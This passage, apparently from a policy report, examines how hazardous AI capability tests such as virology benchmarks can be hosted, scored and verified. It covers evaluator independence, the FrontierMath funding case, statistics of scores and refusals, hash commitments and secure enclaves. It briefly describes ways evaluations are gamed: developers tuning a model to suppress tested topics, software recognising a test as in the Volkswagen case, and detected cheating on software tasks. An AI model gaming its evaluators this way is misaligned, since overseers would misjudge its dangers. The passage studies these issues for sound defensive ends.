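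*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that none becomes too familiar with a company. Rotation is sensible for auditors, who can all work from the same public standards, but it has an unusual drawback for a hazardous test, because each new host must either get a copy of the questions or write its own.

A subtler problem arises when an evaluator sells tests to the companies it assesses. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies. SecureBio licenses its tests to several of the developers whose models it assesses. The letter doesn't cover SecureBio's assessments from outside these companies, but the same concern applies, and its seriousness depends on how much SecureBio earns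 from the licences.

Staff also move between companies and evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to one evaluation organisation whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. This would be hard to avoid altogether, because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned by working for a company that builds them.

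### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is the best-known example of a developer paying for a supposedly private test and receiving most of it, though its questions cover advanced mathematics and are not hazardous.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created the FrontierMath test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

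Epoch was still finalising the holdout, planned at 50 problems, when it published this account. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This protects the test less than the word "holdout" suggests, because a company with strong mathematicians could work out some of the answers or train its model on similar problems.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the test in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then made the partnership public but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Its contract had always allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically.

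In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch reported a verbal agreement that the material would not be used in training, and a commenter advised getting it in writing. Epoch's account contains no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and OpenAI supported having a holdout. But readers comparing OpenAI's score with a competitor's could not rule out such training, and for a while they did not know it was a possibility.

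With a hazardous test, a contract like this would give one developer the dangerous questions and the answer key, and let it decide which other researchers could see them. The terms also matter to the people who write the questions. A commenter in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* thought that a number of FrontierMath's contributors cared about AI safety and would have declined to take part had they known the terms. A virologist who writes questions about dangerous pathogens has at least as much reason to ask who will own them.

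### What the host needs from the developer

Getting a model to test is a separate problem from keeping the questions safe. Charnock and colleagues sort the access an outside evaluator might receive into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. This can include a "helpful-only" version of the model, without trained refusals, and the ability to turn off safety filters. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model.

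Black-box access is enough to score a model on a hidden test, as long as its refusals have been removed. If the developer also returns log-probabilities (which show how likely the model was to produce each possible piece of text), the host can measure how strongly the model favours the right answer without asking the question many times. Charnock and colleagues value this mainly because it makes results more precise. For a hazardous test, fewer repeats would also mean fewer copies of each question in the developer's logs.

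Testing a model after further training shows how dangerous it could become if someone were determined to improve it. This matters most for models whose weights will be public. But if the training has to happen on the developer's systems, the host must upload hazardous training material as well as hazardous questions.

Developers also have reasons to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and that an honest one working for several companies might leak one company's secrets to another. They think technical controls and contracts can handle most of these risks. The developer still has to vet the host, though, and a new or little-known host may struggle to get the model versions it needs.

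The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It doesn't specify what level of access to the model is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that minor updates might need only black-box access, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box or white-box access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give evaluators access free of charge, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports. The EU's AI Office has also published a workshop report on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent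 external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

Twenty business days would be much longer than recent testing periods. SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5, for example, covered six weekdays. That is enough time for a host to run an existing set of questions, but the host can't easily design a new test to follow up a surprising score, or rerun a test that went wrong.

### Deciding whose models to test

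Suppose someone who cannot bake is training a model to give baking advice. The builder can collect recipes and run the training, but can't tell whether the advice is getting better. If a host scores any model for anyone, the builder can find out by submitting the model. The builder can train ten versions on different material, submit them all, keep the best one and start again from there, without ever seeing a question or learning anything about baking.

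When a test measures how well a model can help someone grow pathogens, the builder can use the score as a *training signal* to learn which changes made the model better at it. NIST advertises such feedback as a benefit of its service, since submitters learn how their models do on a growing number of tasks, and for a genomics test it is a benefit.

The signal doesn't have to be precise to be useful. On a test of 322 questions, the length of the original Virology Capabilities Test, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, assuming the questions are independent draws. A gain of two points could easily be luck, but from a gain of ten the builder could conclude that the new training material had probably helped.

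How much such a builder needs the host depends on the kind of test. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose makers had left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Some of the same researchers trained it further on viruses that infect humans. It then did better at predicting sequences they had held back and which variants of the virus behind COVID-19 could escape the immune system. The researchers could make part of that test by setting aside some of their data, and a malicious builder could do the same. A test of practical laboratory advice is much harder to make, because somebody has to know which advice is right. SecureBio needed dozens of virologists for that, and a hosted score on such a test would give a builder the benefit of their judgement.

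This worry can be overstated. A group able to train a strong biological model may well have a biologist in it. Researchers trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model need the same score, to see whether it falls, so turning away outsiders hampers some of the people working on the problem. The risk is greatest when a host gives quick, repeated feedback on versions of a model that nobody else has seen. A single score for a finished model gives its builder much less information.

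The same distinction came up in the discussion of FrontierMath. One commenter saw little harm in Epoch running a private test only on newly released models, but thought that letting OpenAI run it at will could help the company build stronger systems faster. The ARC Prize Foundation tells companies that its test is "Not a Development Tool" and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. Its concern is fair measurement, but the rule would work just as well for the host of a hazardous test set. To enforce it, the host has to know who its submitters are, because otherwise someone could submit repeatedly under different names.

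Vetting can put small developers at a disadvantage. The ARC Prize Foundation will list a commercial model on its verified leaderboard only if the company behind the API earns more than $10 million a month, which excludes almost every start-up and university that offers its own model commercially. The reasoning is that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to make a generally useful model, not one tuned to the benchmark's coloured-grid puzzles. That makes some sense as a defence against cheating, but revenue would be a crude test of who can be trusted with feedback about pathogens, even though a large company is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

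The foundation's spending limit of $10,000 per run may also exclude systems that do well by using a lot of computing power. On a puzzle test, this only leaves a gap in the leaderboard, but on a hazardous test it could lead a host to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

Outsiders can also post results on ARC's community leaderboard, and the foundation refunds up to $2,500 of the cost of each new high score it verifies. ARC's open-source requirement spreads good ideas for solving puzzles, but if a host for hazardous test sets copied it, people would have to publish the most dangerous systems they had built.

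SecureBio's right to decline a test when protections are inadequate is the rule that best fits the danger, because it depends on what might go wrong rather than on company size. It is also the vaguest, with no published threshold or appeal process, so a small developer can't tell in advance whether it would qualify.

Health research offers a possible middle course. The secure data environments that Bloomfield and colleagues take as their model often use the Five Safes, a framework for assessing the people, project, data, setting and outputs. Under this framework, the host of a test would check who is asking and why, then decide how much detail to send back. A university group with a known supervisor and a plausible study could qualify even if it had no revenue. The host would need staff to do the checking, which is a significant burden for a nonprofit.

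Foreign developers face a legal obstacle as well. SecureBio names export controls among the laws it takes advice on. American export rules can restrict sending certain technical information abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. They generally exempt published information, so a question that would be exempt if published might not be if its owner keeps it secret. A host that queries a foreign company's API sends its questions to that company, and possibly to another country, and whether the rules apply will depend on the question.

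If the foreign model has public weights, the host can avoid this by downloading the model and running it on its own machines. Nobody has to apply, and the questions stay with the host. But if the host then publishes the score, the developer still gets its feedback, and anyone looking for a model to misuse can see the score too.

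## What can outsiders replicate when they see only scores?

In April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, beating every other model it had tested and every human expert who had taken the test. A reader who doubts this result might suspect an error in running the test, an unusually favorable prompt, a wrong answer key or a test that has little to do with bioweapons. Each possibility requires a different check, and most of the checks require more information than the score.

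### Six kinds of check

The most literal check is to rerun the same model on the same questions, which catches accidents such as a run that stopped halfway. Running a different model shows whether a score is unusual. Changing the prompts or tools shows how much the result depends on the setup. For example, SecureBio's own experts found that rewording a request sometimes weakened GPT-5.5's refusals. Regrading marks the same answers again with a different rule or grader.

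People can also check the test itself for faulty items, such as a question with two defensible answers or a wrong answer in the key. Or they can ask whether the test measures the danger it names, since a model could score highly on a written test about bread and still be unable to help someone whose dough is stuck to the table.

The table assumes a host that accepts models and returns one total for each.

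| Check | With scores only | With the host's help | With the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same model | Yes, if the host accepts it again and the same version still exists | The host can report each run separately | Outsiders need not trust the host |
| Test another model | Yes, if the host accepts it | The host can match the settings of earlier tests | Outsiders can test models the host turns away |
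| Change prompts or tools | Only if the submitter supplies them | The host can run variations on request | Outsiders can try any variation |
| Regrade answers | No | The host can apply another marking rule | Possible, given the key and the model's answers too |
| Find faulty items | No | The host can flag items that almost every model fails | Necessary to confirm a fault |
| Judge whether the test measures the danger | Partly, from a published description | The host can publish studies that compare scores with other evidence | Necessary to check that the items fit the description |

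### Repeating the GPT-5.5 test

An exact repeat would need the unfiltered version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio had for eight days. The public release isn't a good substitute, because its filters would block some questions and OpenAI may have changed the model before launch. The questions are easier to get, since SecureBio licenses them to several developers. Tests are much easier to repeat on a model with public weights. Any other licensee of the questions could download Beam and rerun Reflection AI's tests.

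Readers who see only scores can compare one SecureBio report with the next, but they can only guess why the results differ. In June 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. In April, it had reported 53.2% for GPT-5.5. Refusals might explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions in April, and if SecureBio marked those as wrong, excluding them would raise the score to about 56%. The other three points could come from a later version of GPT-5.5, from running it inside Codex (OpenAI's software for coding agents) or from a change in the marking. SecureBio could probably resolve this with a brief explanation.

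Two total scores can match by accident. Beam and GPT-5.5 both scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Beam took the 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 revision, while GPT-5.5 took all 322 questions of an older version, most of which include an image.

Regrading matters because small marking decisions can change scores. The software that ran Reflection AI's tests prompted models to reply in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS", and when some models copied the dollar sign, it treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed the fault and removed the sign before marking. Without that fix, an outsider who saw only the totals would have mistaken the formatting problem for a lack of virology knowledge.

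A model's rank can also depend on how its scores are summarised. On the task of getting DNA past commercial screening, Beam ranked eleventh of 13 models by its average score (27.9%) but fifth by its best of three attempts (51.6%). A reader worried about an attacker who can keep trying might prefer the best-of-three figure. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, a judgement nobody can redo without the transcripts.

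### What the "± 0.3%" measures

SecureBio's April report doesn't define the "±" on GPT-5.5's virology score of 52%. It can't be the margin of error for the model's real ability, because 322 questions are too few to estimate that ability so precisely.

If the 322 questions are treated as a sample from all the virology problems SecureBio might have asked about, a score of 52% has a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 46.5% to 57.5%. This interval is probably a little too narrow, because 68 experts wrote the questions and those by the same expert may resemble each other.

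The ± 0.3 almost certainly measures how much the score varies when the same model retakes the test. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and averaged the results. If 0.3 is the standard error of an average of ten runs, individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, or three questions out of 322. That is plausible for a model that usually gives the same answer to the same question. If 0.3 is the standard deviation of the runs themselves, a typical run differed from the average by only one question, which is hard to believe. Justen (2025, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*) also ran each test ten times, but the chart in Justen's summary uses standard deviations, so the measure reported varies.

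Either way, the figure measures only how consistent the answers are on the same test. Giving a student the same exam ten times wouldn't show how the student would do on a different exam. More runs reduce the 0.3 but barely change the 2.8.

A host can report the wider error without revealing anything hazardous. For example, *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) introduces a test of how well AI agents track pathogens through their genomes. Access to most of the tasks is restricted, but the paper calculates a pass rate for each task and error intervals across tasks rather than runs.

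### Comparing two models

Reflection AI reported that Beam came first among 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with 61%. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and three other models scored 60%. The test has 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The differences between these five models are too small to rank them from the totals alone.

A *paired comparison* can often do better. Both models answered the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects them alike. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong are evidence of which is better.

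Suppose model A gets 167 of 322 questions right and model B gets 154. The 13-question lead could arise in very different ways.

| | Only A right | Only B right | Chance of so lopsided a split if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that mostly agree | 15 | 2 | About 1 in 400 |
| Models that often disagree | 80 | 67 | About 3 in 10 |

A is clearly better on this kind of question in the top row, but its lead in the bottom row could easily be luck. The totals are identical, so a reader who has only totals can't tell which case applies. A reader who treats the scores as independent would get a standard error of about 4 points for a 4-point difference, and would wrongly dismiss the top-row result.

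For public tests, other people can collect the missing data. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table of right and wrong answers for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, covering 19 models and 1,792 items. Only 39% of the cells are filled, so some pairs of models may have few questions in common. SecureBio releases only overall figures. But a host could support a paired comparison without publishing a table, by calculating the standard error of the difference and printing it next to the two scores.

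### Refusals

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 refused only 0.1% of the time. SecureBio notes that the two models that did better on the questions they answered, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4, refused far more often (35% and over 90%, respectively).

The Opus 4 result is nearly worthless as a measure of ability. If the April version had about 100 questions, like the July one, Opus 4 answered fewer than ten. Those questions are not a random sample either, since a model that refuses most questions presumably answers the ones that look most harmless, which may be easier or harder than the rest. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its chart.

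Suppose GPT-5.4 got 70% right on the questions it answered. Its score on the whole test without refusals could then be anywhere from 45.5%, if it got all the refused questions wrong, to 80.5%, if it got them all right. GPT-5.5's 64.7% falls within that range, so nobody can tell which model has more knowledge of these pathogens. To find out, the host would need to test a version of GPT-5.4 that does not refuse.

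Hosts also have to choose how to count refusals. Reflection AI marks them as wrong on three of its four knowledge tests and doesn't report them separately. On World-Class Biology it reports scores both ways, and Beam ranks eighth when refusals count as wrong and sixth when they are left out. The effect can be much larger with other models and tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine biology tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%.

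It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. On some protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5's responses included a statement that it could not help, followed by correct answers as part of a safer "alternative". On one task, every run included such a statement, yet the model still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score excludes every run with a refusal statement, so that task has no corrected score. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it excludes what may be the most worrying runs, in which a model gives dangerous help despite a refusal statement. An outsider would need to read those runs to count them differently.

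### What readers have found in published tests

The best evidence of what is lost by keeping a test secret comes from tests that anyone can read. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) published 2,500 questions by specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, then checked the chemistry and biology questions against the published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

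Phan and colleagues ran their own check and found fewer faults, though still far too many to ignore. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate was 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against an answer, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from the rule for counting disagreement.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole test, passing 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. A repair could be as small as a fix to the notation or the worked solution, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may be artificial. Human experts made the final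 decisions, but the team, from Alibaba, used AI models to help find and repair faults, which could have shifted the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

A wrong answer key mostly lowers the scores of models that answer correctly, so errors in a test of dangerous abilities make a model look less dangerous than it is. If 5% of the keys in the old virology test (16 questions) were wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%. SecureBio had other experts review each question, so there is no particular reason to think the virology test has as high an error rate as Humanity's Last Exam. But a reader who has only the total score can't measure that rate.

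Some faults in a test show up in the pattern of results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models handle statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that no model, or only one, had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in an exam with 25 such questions. A host could run the same search on a hidden test without showing anyone the items, but the search would miss any error that the models share with the person who wrote the key.

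Other faults appear only when somebody redoes the work. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, reviewed 205 tasks in BixBench, a public set of biological data-analysis problems. Some questions left out a necessary detail, such as whether "across all comparisons" meant genes that appeared in every comparison or in at least one. Others were out of date because the software or databases behind the reference answer had changed. A hidden test can go out of date in the same way, and fewer people are able to notice.

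### Publishing the design but not the questions

Truong and colleagues want tests to have private content and a public design. They base their case for secrecy partly on economic theory. In one model they cite, an employer can get workers to spread their effort more widely by hiding how much each part of a job counts towards pay. Likewise, a developer who doesn't know which questions are coming has more reason to improve its AI model in general. Truong and colleagues reject both full openness and full secrecy. Supporters of full openness would fight contamination by constantly adding new questions, while supporters of full secrecy care less about whether others can reproduce a result.

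From what SecureBio has published about the virology test's design, readers of the GPT-5.5 assessment can see that 52% is a strong score, but that it doesn't show that the model can run an experiment.

The proposal is less clear about marking. Truong and colleagues list the marking rule and the method of averaging as private content, but later include "scoring criteria" in the design that should be public. For a hazardous test, the general rule should be public. A score of 52% means something very different depending on whether the test allows partial credit and counts refusals as failures, and neither fact would help anyone grow a virus. The case for publishing the detailed rubric is weaker, because it may list approaches worth trying.

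Truong and colleagues conclude that rules for combining and reporting results need protection too, but their own example of gaming also points towards openness. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, and published only the strongest. Requiring the site to publish every version's score would have stopped Meta from picking its best result, whereas hiding the ranking formula would not.

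Knowing how a test was designed can't replace reading its questions. The public design of Humanity's Last Exam showed that the review was hurried, which was a fair warning that something might be wrong, but people had to read the questions to find out how much was wrong.

The comparison with the SAT fails on validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The College Board can check its scores against college grades, but nobody can check virology scores against later bioweapons attacks. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has convened a working group on interpreting such tests, and writes in its overview that none of them "directly measure biological risk". Some measure what a model knows, others how well its safeguards work, and others how much it improves a person's performance.

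The nearest equivalent to college grades is a trial in which people attempt a task with a model's help. Reflection AI ran one with 20 participants, comparing Beam with Kimi K3, another open model, as help in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and found no statistically significant difference between the models. It was too small to validate the virology test, but larger trials could show whether people do better with models that score well on it.

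The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how hard each task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many biology tasks no longer tell models apart, and that recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. A five-point rise in the total score looks the same whether it comes from those tasks or from easy ones, so the host needs to publish this kind of analysis along with the design.

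A published design can also reveal too much. SecureBio names the groups of viruses its pathogen test covers. This helps readers and is probably harmless, since biologists already know which viruses are worrying. But SecureBio declined to name one of the topics in BioTIER, and it is right to make such exceptions. A precise list of topics could also help a developer that wants a *low* score on a test of dangerous knowledge, by letting it suppress only the topics tested.

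Publishing a design once is not enough, because developers can run the same test differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report gave useful details that the others left out, and the developers used different variants of the virology test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the reporting standard behind that comparison in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Two of them work at SecureBio, so one of the main hosts has helped decide what a good report should contain.

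### Partial remedies

The easiest improvement is to give each version of a test a number or date and print it next to every score. Reflection AI, for example, names the 24 July 2026 release of the virology test and the 9 July 2026 release of the pathogen test. Readers can therefore see that Reflection AI's 52% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% come from different tests. SecureBio's April report gives the number of questions for some tests but no release dates.

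If the host gives only a date, outsiders have to take its word that nothing else changed. A *hash commitment* lets an inspector check. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file. Before testing begins, the host publishes the fingerprint of a file containing the questions, the answer key and the marking instructions. An inspector who later gets to see the file can compute its fingerprint again and compare the two to see whether the host has altered it. The host should add a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint, or outsiders could guess at the contents and check their guesses against it.

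A hash commitment would stop a host from quietly dropping questions that a favoured model got wrong. It can't show whether the questions are good. It also can't show that the host ran only the committed file, because that requires attestation from secure hardware. SecureBio's published practices don't include hash commitments, although adding them would take almost no effort.

Having another vetted team inspect the questions would help more, because no other remedy deals directly with faulty items. The team would need to read only a sample. If it drew 100 of the 322 virology questions at random and found 18 faulty, the rate for the whole test would probably lie between 12% and 24%. The team could publish that rate without describing any question. It would have to agree beforehand on how many dissenting experts make an answer faulty, since that choice changed the rate for Humanity's Last Exam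 from 18% to 25%.

Every inspector is another person who has read the material, which is a serious risk with the most dangerous questions. The host can reduce that risk by having inspectors work on its premises and take away only notes. Licensed developers already have many of the questions, so they could report faults at no extra risk. Reflection AI's discovery about the dollar sign shows that they do find them. But a developer has a stake in its own model's score, so it shouldn't be the only inspector.

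A separate group could also write a rival test to the same published specification. If both tests ranked models in much the same order, the result wouldn't depend on one group's choice of questions or mistakes, but a disagreement would be hard to interpret. SecureBio modelled its molecular biology and pathogen tests on the virology test, and all three use the same format, but Reflection AI ranked Beam eighth of 13 on molecular biology, joint third on virology and first on pathogens. Those tests cover different subjects, so the ranks should differ somewhat, but two groups working from the same specification could easily differ in emphasis too. A rival test would also need its own virologists and create a second set of questions to guard.

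Releasing retired questions would let anyone judge their quality. This works for questions that are sensitive mainly because of contamination. Some old questions from the virology test might qualify, because the test leaves out the most hazardous material. The host would be tempted to release only the good ones, so it could choose questions by public lottery, withhold any that fail a hazard review and state how many it withheld. If the host had published a separate fingerprint for each question at the start, readers could also confirm that the released questions were in the original test. The sample would still lean towards harmless topics, so readers would learn least about the questions on the most dangerous ones.

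## Can secure hardware keep the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator?

In every arrangement described so far, either the developer can read the questions or the host gets a copy of the model. A secure enclave offers a way to avoid both. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions into a computer that neither can look inside, the test runs there, and only an agreed result comes out. In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tried this with a commercial model and unpublished prompts, some of them about weapons. The test ran, but Google kept more control over the system than "double-blind" suggests.

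### The mutual privacy problem

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) names the difficulty and defines it exactly. The model's owner, M, has information Iₘ and wants to keep part of it, Pₘ, from the evaluator. The evaluator, E, who is usually also the host, has information Iₑ and wants to keep part of it, Pₑ, from the owner. For the test to go ahead, the evaluator may require part of Iₘ, called Rₑ, and the owner may require part of Iₑ, called Rₘ.

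A *privacy problem* exists if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅). The paper's wording swaps the two parties, but its symbols are clear. The problem is a *mutual privacy problem* if the owner also requires something the evaluator wants to hide (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅). "Information" here includes models, datasets and assurances, such as the assurance that a secret has stayed secret.

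Suppose a company has a baking model and a tester has secret baking questions. The model's weights belong to Pₘ, because they were expensive to train and a rival could copy them. They also belong to Rₑ, because the tester can't score a model without using it. The questions belong to Pₑ. They also belong to Rₘ, though less obviously. The company doesn't have to know the questions for someone to test its model, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it wants to be sure the tester is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch, which exposes the questions. The company has more reason to watch a hazardous test, because the tester often gets a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

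Evaluators may want to hide their methods too. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how the emission controls worked. But hiding methods also limits how much the developer can help. After an outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the evaluators find more if they had known more about the approach.

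Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements protect the developer far better than the evaluator. Testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. They suggest a neutral intermediary, cryptography and secure hardware as possible remedies.

### How an enclave works

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit over a network. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it. A secure enclave keeps the data encrypted in memory as well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the Google pilot, explains how.

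The manufacturer burns secret numbers, unique to each chip, into the hardware. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates vouching for the public keys. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip and not from a program imitating one.

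Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a second key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. A technician at the cloud company who copied the memory could not read it.

Encrypted memory doesn't help if the program inside sends the questions to the developer, so both parties also need to know what software is running. The enclave *measures* its software to show them. As each layer loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the layer before it computes a hash of it, the same kind of short fingerprint a host can use to commit to a set of questions. The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce the *attestation* report.

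A hash shows which software the enclave is running, but not what that software does. *Reproducible builds* let outsiders connect the hash to source code they can read. The software's makers publish the code and set up the build process so that anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and so the same hash. A sceptical evaluator can read the code, build it and compare the hashes. A single outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution by publishing it.

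Each party checks the enclave's report for itself before releasing anything. It confirms that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hashes match the software it expects. It also sends the enclave a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The report includes a public key that the enclave created at startup. Each party uses this key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, then sends its weights or questions through it.

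Everyone who uses an enclave still has to trust the chip maker, because the lowest layers of software are closed. Trask and colleagues say that breaking the guarantees would take collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker, which is probably too optimistic. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on enclaves, including one that uses malicious interrupts and another that confuses the processor about where its memory is. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research group FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so a skilled operator with the machine in its own building might not need the chip maker's help.

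### What the alternatives cost

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Microsoft Research India that can run a private test in several ways, and compares the overhead of three. With a trusted third party, the developer and the evaluator give the model and the questions to an outside organisation, much as NIST proposes. With an enclave, they send them to protected hardware. With *secure multi-party computation*, each side keeps its secrets on its own computer, and the two computers work out the result together by exchanging scrambled messages.

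The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on a test of 5,153 items.

| Method | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test | What both sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB | The third party |
| Enclave | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB | The chip maker and the software inside |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB | The cryptography, and that the other side follows the protocol |

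The enclave added about 1% to the running time. It added about 18% for BERT, a much smaller model, so some of the overhead may be fixed and matter less as models grow. Multi-party computation took about 230 times as long, and at that rate the whole test would take about 17.5 hours, compared with less than five minutes in the enclave.

A host could accept a running time of 17 hours, but the amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The method sends about 39 GB per item, which takes about 13 seconds on the network Rajore and colleagues used, so communication probably takes up nearly all of the running time. The leading commercial models are far larger than Llama 2 7B. The method also requires everyone to know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which most leading developers keep secret. For now, the enclave is the only one of the three that is fast and doesn't require handing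 the secrets to an outside organisation.

This approach needs suitable hardware. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had ordinary processors but no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. To fit Llama 3.1 8B into the available memory, they compressed its weights to four bits each.

| | Enclave, no GPU | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
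|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it required renting a larger machine, which made it 2.2 times as expensive as the same setup without one. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU, mostly because it ran without a GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times over GPU inference, but that figure is for a processor without the enclave.

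These speeds would be impractical for a serious test. Putting 322 questions to a model ten times each, as SecureBio does with its virology test, would take about ten days if each answer ran to 500 tokens, compared with a little over two hours on the GPU. The lower accuracy is also a problem. Compression probably accounts for much of the drop from the GPU's 58.9%, though the runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A test of dangerous abilities that weakens the model to fit it into the enclave will make the model look safer than it is.

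Enclaves with GPUs remove most of the expense, so the more lasting contribution of Attestable Audits is its record-keeping. When the test ends, the enclave publishes a signed statement that links the final score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement proves that the host ran the test on the questions it had committed to, which a hash commitment alone can't do. It also guards against a developer that submits one version of a model and sells another. If the developer later serves the model to customers through an enclave, they can check that its hash matches that of the tested model.

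Rajore and colleagues use an enclave to strengthen inspections of the questions. The enclave accepts only items that match the evaluator's earlier commitments, so a dishonest evaluator can't show an inspector a good test and then run a bad one. If the inspector reads 100 random items and finds no faults, it is very unlikely that more than 5% of the test is faulty. If 5% were faulty, a sample of that size would miss every faulty item only about 0.6% of the time.

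Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts most. They acknowledge that this makes the score more credible but the secrets less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them. For dangerous questions, using a single maker would be wiser.

### From five public questions to a commercial model

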